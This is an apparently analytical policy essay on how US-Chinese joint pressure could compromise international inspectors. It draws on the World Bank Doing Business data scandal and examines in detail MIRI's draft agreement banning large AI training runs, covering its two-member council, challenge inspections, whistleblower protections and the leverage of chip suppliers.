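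If the agency is impartial, it will always decide correctly. The inspectorate therefore wants the agency to take over even when the likelihood is 20 percent. It raises the alarm every time, and because the government knows this, the government learns nothing from the alarm.

If the agency is so cautious that it shuts down every site it investigates, the inspectorate has a reason to avoid false alarms. When there is a 20 percent chance that a site should be shut down, raising the alarm leads to a mistake 80 percent of the time and staying silent leads to one only 20 percent of the time, so the inspectorate stays silent. At 80 percent the odds are reversed, and it raises the alarm. The government can believe the warning because it knows that the inspectorate would not lightly hand power to such an agency. With these numbers, a more than 25 percent chance that the agency will overreact is enough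 to keep the inspectorate honest.

An agency that tends to do nothing does not have this effect. The inspectorate loses nothing and might gain something by giving that agency control, so it again raises the alarm every time. Fang and Stone conclude that the organisation can persuade a government only when the organisation disagrees with the domestic expert and holds the more moderate position.

An inspectorate should therefore welcome critics who think it too soft. If a government's own hawkish analysts have long suspected a country, a violation report from more cautious inspectors is persuasive. But the model assumes that the inspectors choose their own message. Once a government suspects that two superpowers dictated the report, it can no longer learn anything from the inspectors' reluctance to empower hawks.

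### How China kept its place in a World Bank ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking shows that trained staff can give in to their superiors. The Bank scored 190 economies each year on how easy their rules made it to run a company. About 60 staff and consultants compiled some 490,000 pieces of data. Like weapons inspectors, they judged governments that owned and financed their employer.

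China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, and its officials complained that this ignored their reforms. The Bank was then asking its members for more capital and needed China's cooperation. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by the law firm WilmerHale, reconstructs what followed. The Bank had hired the firm to investigate, and its lawyers interviewed more than three dozen current and former Bank employees.

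The draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th. China had improved, but similar countries had improved more. On 16 October 2017 a leader of the team approved the report for printing. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, met the team's leaders and told them to include Hong Kong's data in China's score, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over on 18 October and rejected that idea for political reasons.

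Georgieva asked the team to try using only the better score of Beijing and Shanghai instead of an average. This raised other countries' scores too, so it did not solve the problem. Paul Romer, a former Bank chief economist, suggests in his *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the staff may have proposed the idea as passive resistance. The senior director responsible for the report then recommended publishing the real figures with an explanation.

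According to the investigators, Georgieva's adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of the ranking, worked with the team's leaders on a different solution. They looked for figures that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the "least damage" elsewhere. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about its effect, and no other country had the same law, so the team could give China more credit without changing any other country's score. They also changed figures on starting a company and paying taxes. The three changes added almost a point to China's score and moved it up seven places, back to 78th.

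Responsibility at the top is still disputed. The investigators concluded that Georgieva and Djankov had pressed for specific changes, and that the president's aides had pressed for a better ranking, presumably at the president's direction. They found no proof that the president had ordered improper changes and did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Djankov denied any role in revising the report. Georgieva told reporters, "I disagree fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role, according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*. In October 2021 the board of the International Monetary Fund, which Georgieva by then led, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show improper conduct and expressed confidence in her.

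According to the investigators, fear of China's reaction was enough to make the Bank's leaders alter the data. Rivalry between the United States and China gave no protection because the changes were secret, and the United States could hardly object to changes it did not know about.

#### How it came out

The team altered data again in 2019, for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Internal auditors later interviewed 15 of its members. Nine said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight admitted doing so, according to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). The same eight reported the irregularities to management in June 2020, two months after Djankov left the Bank.

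Employees told the investigators that they saw no point in refusing instructions from the top. Fear of retaliation was strongest among consultants on short contracts, some of whom would have lost the right to stay in the United States along with their jobs. Tenure seems to have reduced the fear, but permanent staff were still afraid, and several blamed lost promotions on their refusal to go along with Djankov.

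The Bank's controls nearly caught the nine changes that staff later reported. The auditors counted 112 alterations that the team had made to three editions after circulating a draft within the Bank, and only those nine lacked a properly documented reason. Anyone who had asked for a written explanation of every late change would have known which ones to investigate.

The Bank halted the ranking in August 2020 and published corrections for the four countries that December (World Bank (2020)). On 16 September 2021 it released the law firm's report and ended the ranking altogether, saying trust in its research was "vital" (World Bank (2021)). Four days later it published an outside panel's review of the ranking's methodology, commissioned in December 2020 to improve the ranking (World Bank's *Report on External Panel Review of Doing Business Methodology* (2021)).

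Outsiders had long criticised the ranking, and Romer had warned that it was easy to manipulate. But these changes became known only when insiders revealed them, two years and eight months after the Bank published the first. By then members had long since agreed to the capital increase. The investigators advised the Bank to consider giving outside researchers the underlying data each year. That would have helped only if the researchers could also see the figures from before the late changes.

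### The case against publicity

Publicity can also make officials timid. Kim (2021), in *Who Wants to Work at a Transparent International Organization?*, models an official who mediates between states and wants a long career. Mediators often have to favour one side temporarily to get a deal. If every member can watch, the official may look biased and lose influence, so doing very little is safer. Capable people may then avoid the job. Kim finds support for this in a comparison of two heads of the world trade system, one who worked mostly in private before 1995 and one who led the more open organization that followed.

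Kim expects the argument to apply less to bodies that mainly monitor compliance, which seems right for an inspectorate's findings. But inspectors also bargain over dates, rooms and equipment. In 2015 Yukiya Amano kept the IAEA's arrangement for sampling at Parchin confidential, and Iran might well have refused to sign it if the terms were going to be made public. An inspectorate could hold such talks in private and still publish what it measured, what the state refused to show and how the staff reached their conclusion.

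A more serious objection is that exposing one violation can encourage others. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson model a powerful state that wants others to obey a rule and alone knows that one country has broken it. Suppose the powerful state gains 10 points for each country that complies and loses 1 point for concealing a violation. If publicity would make the violator back down, exposure is best, because the violator and its neighbour both comply and the powerful state gets 20 points. If the violator would not back down and the neighbour would copy it on finding out, exposure yields nothing, while concealment keeps the neighbour complying and yields 9 points.

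The United States made a similar choice over Israel. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. They feared that public confirmation would push Arab states to seek a bomb or a Soviet nuclear guarantee and discourage other countries from joining the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Richard Nixon and Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir agreed to keep the programme secret. The silence may well have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but other governments had to decide whether to renounce them without knowing who already had them.

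Carnegie and Carson contrast this with monitoring by an international body, which they assume cannot choose to hide a violation. That assumption is a useful rule for designing an inspectorate. If the statute requires the head to publish every finding by a fixed date, the head cannot withhold one as too dangerous, and neighbouring states have less reason to suspect a hidden violation. But the rule applies only to what inspectors know, and a superpower that prefers concealment can withhold its satellite images from them.

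### When the best-informed outsiders want the same answer

Under joint pressure, the two governments best able to detect a false finding no longer have a reason to expose it.

The model of overruling gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the joint case, each superpower gained 5 points, from 3 to 8, by replacing an honest finding with a false one. If the only penalty is a loss of 20 points when somebody exposes the fraud, they will hold back only if they think exposure is at least 25 percent likely. A hostile superpower watching for fraud might raise the chance of exposure to 40 percent, enough to deter them. Without one, the chance might be 10 percent, and the false finding would go ahead.

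Staff could make up some of the difference. If each person who knew about the change had an independent 5 percent chance of revealing it in time, the chance of exposure would be 14 percent with three people and 34 percent with eight. Requiring several people to sign for every late change would then deter fraud by itself. This calculation can mislead, however, because staff may not decide independently. At the World Bank's Doing Business report, eight people who feared the same superiors all kept quiet, then came forward together once the danger had eased.

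The remaining outsiders would help more against a false accusation than against a false clearance. A falsely accused country has good reason to complain, and it can invite foreign scientists and journalists to the suspected site, though it cannot prove that it has no other sites. If the superpowers instead want inspectors to clear a guilty friend, the government that knows most about the violation has no reason to expose it. Commercial satellites might reveal a suspicious building in either case. Many of the best satellites belong to American or Chinese companies that need their governments' permission to operate, so European firms would be an important alternative.

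When the United States and China keep silent about each other's violations, there may be no altered report to leak. The staff can still publish a list of every visit they requested and every refusal. To guard against other frauds, they can keep the original measurements and every draft where no single government can delete them. The eight World Bank employees spoke only after the person they feared had gone, and the questions about Iran returned only after the six powers had fallen out. If the United States and China fell out, either would have a reason to look for those records and could easily check the old finding against them.

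## How much room a US-Chinese AI agreement would leave its inspectors

Whether staff could keep drafts and measurements beyond any one government's reach would depend on the inspectorate's founding text. The most detailed draft of such a text for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group whose staff expect superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration, call its numbers guesses and admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign anything like it.

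The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Smaller runs above 10^22 operations would need approval. Like most proposals for inspecting AI, the agreement relies on tracking hardware. States would have to declare any group of linked or neighbouring AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

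### A council of two

The inspectorate in this plan, the Coalition Technical Body, answers to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The two countries must agree to appoint the body's director-general to a four-year term, adopt its budget or approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. They can also recall the director-general early if both agree. Either country alone can veto a decision of the technical body. Only council members owe contributions, so the two would pay the whole regular budget, compared with about 42 percent under the UN scale.

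The consensus rule would have kept José Bustani in office, whom the United States gathered enough votes to remove despite Russian and Chinese opposition. On this council, Washington could not dismiss a head whom Beijing supported, but it could still refuse a second term or block the budget. If both governments wanted the head gone, no other government would have a vote to prevent it.

National officials would do much of the inspecting. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to approve any run above 10^22 operations in writing, at the site, before it could start. The two countries would also interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and carry out their own checks through their intelligence services. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it received or produced, unfiltered. By contrast, Celso Amorim's panel on Iraq had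 recommended that information flow only from governments to inspectors.

Scher and colleagues chose this design because the United States and China lead the world in AI, and no agreement would work without them. The two countries distrust each other, so each would insist on doing its own analysis. A small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes, and because both members must consent, neither can loosen the limits alone. The drafters also leave room for more members, including states with "specific leverage over AI development", although MIRI's *Summary* from May 2026 describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two countries.

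These reasons are good if the main danger is that one superpower cheats the other, but they are weak if both act against another country. The drafters compare their council to the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members.

### What an earlier draft would have allowed

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have spread control much more widely. It is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for such a ban.

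| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | United States and China, who may add others |
| Appointing or recalling the head | Two-thirds of the council | Consensus |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus |
| Budget | All parties adopt it and contribute | The council adopts it and its members contribute |
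| Data on declared training runs | Stay with the inspectorate unless it finds a violation, then go to all parties | Go to the United States and China |
| Amendments | Any party can block one | Consensus of the council |

Under the earlier draft, if all 15 council members voted, the United States and China would have needed eight others to dismiss the head and six others to stop an inspection. Eight of the other 13 members could also have approved a visit to an American or Chinese data centre. The host might have refused entry, but the refusal would have been public. The later draft removes that possibility, probably to make the two countries more likely to join.

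Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model for challenge inspections, but that convention has the opposite default. An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours, so two superpowers opposed to an inspection would need 29 other members to vote with them to stop it. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the procedure would hold up under pressure.

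### An undeclared cluster in a third country

Suppose a middle-sized country has joined the agreement. American satellites show new cooling equipment at a disused aluminium smelter, and Chinese shipping records suggest that chips equal to about 1,000 H100s went there. The American and Chinese governments both have other quarrels with the country and are sure it is cheating. Inspectors find the equivalent of 40 H100s running existing AI models, next to empty racks with power and cooling for many more.

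The country has broken the agreement, because the cluster's 40 H100s exceed the limit of 16. But the breach is much smaller than the council expected. On the drafters' assumptions, 1,000 H100s could reach the banned 10^24 operations in about 12 days, while 40 would need 292. An honest report would describe a small undeclared cluster, no sign of a forbidden training run and some unexplained empty racks.

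The council could have avoided this awkward report by not sending inspectors, because Article XI lets it decide whether a violation has occurred and no article requires a visit first. If it approves a visit, Article X gives the inspected country some protection, since both that country and the state that requested the inspection can reject individual inspectors. The country must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. In this case they saw no chips leave, which ought to count in the country's favour.

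The inspectors then pass what is "pertinent" to the council. Other parties have no right to see the report. In a dispute, the council shares the information it considers appropriate, so even the accused country might receive only extracts.

The council also decides whether there has been a violation. The IAEA's board makes the formal judgement on compliance too, but its 35 member governments see the director-general's report first. Under the US-Chinese agreement, the two governments that made the accusation would read the evidence and write the conclusion. Without falsifying anything, they could cite the 40 chips as proof of a violation and the empty racks as proof of a larger plan, and leave out what the chips were being used for.

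The director-general might be able to publish the full report under Article XIII, which permits the release of detailed information if the director-general thinks it may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The clause belongs to an article about testing AI models, and MIRI describes the details of those tests as "secret by default", but a bold director-general might apply it to an inspection. It would still be easier to justify releasing a report that found a danger than one that cleared a suspect, since revealing that the suspect had only 40 chips would not obviously reduce the risk of extinction. Either superpower could veto the release if it heard in time, and the two together could recall the director-general afterwards.

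The council may then require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Any party may also take such action without the council's approval if it has "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Force is supposed to be proportionate and a last resort. The attacker must also publish a statement of its purpose and targets, which in this example would be the only public account of the smelter that the agreement required.

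The inspectors' evidence on how the chips were used matters most at this point. Under Article II, unauthorised development that breaks the training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, and the 40 chips had not been used to break any. An attacker would have to ignore or dispute that part of the report. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but it needs consensus to condemn one, so an American or Chinese attacker could block its own condemnation.

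| Step | Who decides | What could happen to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sending inspectors (Article X) | Both superpowers | Ignored in advance, if they judge without a visit |
| Passing on the report (Article X) | Technical body, then the council | Withheld from other parties |
| Declaring a violation (Article XI) | Both superpowers | Changed by selection and wording |
| Publishing details (Article XIII) | Director-general, subject to either's veto | Withheld |
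| Sanctions or force (Articles XI and XII) | Both superpowers, or one party alone | Ignored |

In the model of overruling, a superpower that replaces a report loses credibility, votes and cooperation. Under this draft, it would lose no votes, because other governments don't vote on anything that matters to the case, and it would lose credibility only if they learned what the inspectors wrote.

In the model, a report stood when the superpowers could not agree on a replacement, but on this council their disagreement blocks both the inspection and the verdict. If Beijing wanted to protect the country with the smelter, it could withhold its consent. Washington would still have any data that the technical body had already collected, and no clause in the draft stops it from publishing an inspection result. Opposing pressure from the two governments would therefore tend to preserve the evidence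 but prevent an official finding.

### When the two look away

Suppose both superpowers are training models with 10^25 operations, ten times the limit, and each knows what the other is doing. They could make the runs legal through an exception to the ban, which the technical body may authorise for work that the director-general considers safe. The two governments choose the director-general. They could also amend the agreement by themselves, though they would first have to send the proposal to all parties with an explanation.

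The United States and China could more quietly leave the rules alone and restrict what inspectors see. Article VII allows foreign inspectors less access to sites that are sensitive for national security. The drafters had military and intelligence computers in mind, and concede that unequal treatment might look unfair. If another party became suspicious and asked for a challenge inspection, the two countries could block it by refusing.

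The staff would have a few powers of their own. The director-general could tighten the limits for 30 days without anyone's approval, and the technical body could order a pause in a training run that looks dangerous, though either superpower could veto the pause. Neither measure would help with a run that the staff do not know about.

The best protection in the draft is for whistleblowers. An engineer who knew about a hidden run could report it to any party, and contracts that demanded silence would be void. Parties would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A party such as Germany or Brazil could then publish the evidence even if the technical body's leaders preferred to suppress it. This would work better for American engineers than for Chinese ones, because the Chinese authorities can stop an engineer from leaving the country.

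Scher and colleagues would probably answer that this scenario is unlikely. They expect governments to sign only once leaders believe that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, and a leader who believes that would not want to overlook a rival's project. This argument is strong when both sides consider a run dangerous, but weaker if each government trusts its own engineers to do the work safely, or if the runs exceed the limit by so little that neither feels threatened.

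The same belief would also make false accusations more likely, and the more frightened the two governments were, the less an honest but uncertain report could protect the accused. If a leader counts a mistaken strike as a loss of 1 and a missed superintelligence project as a loss of 1,000, striking looks worthwhile whenever the chance of such a project is above 0.1 percent. Inspectors who reported that they were 99 percent sure a site had no such project would leave the chance at 1 percent, still ten times the threshold for a strike.

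### Where AI differs from uranium

If the United States and China had an exemption like the one nuclear powers have, most of the world's AI computing would escape inspection. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers and found that, in March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China about 15 percent. These shares are rough, because the data covered no more than a fifth of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since. If the shares are close to right, inspectors with free access everywhere except those two countries could inspect about a tenth of the world's AI computing.

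Commercial secrecy is also a bigger problem than it was when West German companies worried about inspectors in their reactors. Under Article IV, anyone planning a training run above 10^22 operations must report all the code and data, and the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training. A finished model may have taken years of work, yet it fits on a few storage drives, so the draft forbids inspectors to take drives or data off the site.

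A company in a third country could also have an honest commercial reason to resist inspection, because the technical body shares information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing, and the company's main competitors are probably American and Chinese. The two governments could then present its reluctance as a sign of guilt. The earlier draft avoided this by keeping data on lawful training runs inside the inspectorate.

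The inspectors' room to act also depends on how fast events move. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates of how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the banned level, and their view of how easily governments could find those clusters.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy |
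| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult |

A state accused under the draft agreement has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A site with 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run before the first deadline. For comparison, American officials estimated in 2015 that Iran would need two to three months to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. A government that wants to act before the inspectors report can always argue that there is no time to wait, and in "time-sensitive situations" the draft relaxes its rule that other measures be tried first.

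There is some reason to doubt that argument, because giving the inspectors a few more days would rarely change the outcome, at least in the agreement's early years. Training a model with more than 10^24 operations is a breach, but many such models already exist, and the drafters set the limit low to leave a margin.

The margin may shrink later. The drafters cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. They would restrict research to stop this, but if the restrictions failed, about 37 chips could do after three years what 1,000 do now. The 40 chips in the smelter would then matter as much as the council first feared. Inspectors would have to judge what a small cluster could achieve as well as count its chips, and that judgment would be more open to pressure than a count.

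Outsiders could seldom check the result of an inspection, because a cluster of 40 chips fits in a back room. Only the operator, the inspectors and perhaps an intelligence agency would have evidence about the smelter. If the country invited foreign scientists in, they could count the chips but not tell what the empty racks had held a month earlier.

### Machines, chips and memory

A few third countries have something that both superpowers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI. Two or three companies, including South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate the market for the fast memory that sits beside those processors.

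The three governments could threaten to halt supplies unless the council published the inspectors' full report on the smelter, but existing data centres would keep running if they did. AI chips last a few years, so a shortage of new ones would take months to have an effect, and a shortage of new lithography machines would take longer still. The council, by contrast, could impose sanctions within days. Halting supplies would also hurt the companies that make them, and smuggling would reduce the effect. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls.

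So far the superpowers have used this leverage more than the countries that hold it have. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. When Washington and Beijing disagree, each of the three can at least expect one side to welcome its help. If the two agreed, a government that cut supplies would anger both the United States, which protects it, and China, one of its largest markets.

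Taiwan would be in the weakest position. Because China claims the island, Scher and colleagues suggest doing what the nuclear inspectors do, which is to let Taiwan declare itself bound and accept inspections without being a party. But only parties may raise a formal concern or request a challenge inspection, so Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, could do neither unless a special arrangement gave it those rights.

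The supplier countries would have the most influence before they joined. The agreement depends on tracking every new AI chip from the factory onwards, which requires access to Taiwanese and South Korean plants. The suppliers could hold out for inspection rules that suited them, as West Germany did before it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would have less freedom after joining. Selling chip-making equipment, even to another party to the agreement, would need the council's consensus, although no clause forces a company to sell.

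The suppliers might ask for seats on the council. If the Netherlands were a third member, the exaggerated verdict on the smelter would fail as long as the Dutch believed the inspectors, even if the other two cared little about their credibility. But the Dutch could also block an honest verdict against a friend. A third seat also wouldn't stop the United States and China from keeping silent about each other, because an inspection in either country would still need that country's consent. To address that problem, the suppliers would do better to demand a published list of every refused request and the chemical convention's default, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

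The path that Scher and colleagues sketch starts with declarations and confidential disclosures between Washington and Beijing, which later become templates for other countries. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps. Timing would be difficult because, by the time Dutch or South Korean signatures became necessary, the two governments might have spent years getting used to rules that suited them both.

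### Proposals with wider control

Some countries have already joined an AI body with a much larger membership. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the organization had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to Xinhua.

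The founding agreement describes the organisation as independent and intergovernmental, based in Shanghai and meant to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction" (China Daily, *Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry wants it to concentrate on practical cooperation and on helping developing countries build capacity. None of that involves checking whether anyone has broken a limit. Members could give it inspectors later, but the United States is not a member. Without American membership, an inspectorate based in Shanghai would have no access to most of the world's AI computing, and Washington would probably treat its findings as Chinese ones. It would therefore face conflicting pressure from the two governments long before any joint pressure.

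The United Nations has gone further in separating experts from governments. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by a large majority over strong American objections, according to *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Other states could appoint experts whom a superpower did not want because the panel assesses research and does not have to enter anyone's data centre. The United Nations' draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) limited both the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI. If an inspectorate inherited that limit, a superpower could keep inspectors out of a site by calling it military.

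Many specialists on US-Chinese relations aim for less than an inspectorate. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommended "AI safety in parallel" as a modest and pragmatic course. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expected Beijing to negotiate in bad faith and wanted a narrow dialogue backed by "maximum pressure" through export controls. If McGuire's view prevails in Washington, both an inspectorate and joint pressure on it will remain hypothetical for some time.

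The most promising idea for third countries may come from work on what the United States and China could prove to each other. In November 2026 Shih and colleagues, a group of American-based, Chinese and other researchers, considered how the two countries could research verification tools that both would trust. One of their three approaches relies on proofs. If anyone with a computer could check such a proof, a laboratory in Seoul could test a claim about an American data centre without asking either government. If the check needed keys or equipment that only the two governments held, everyone else would still have to take their word for it.
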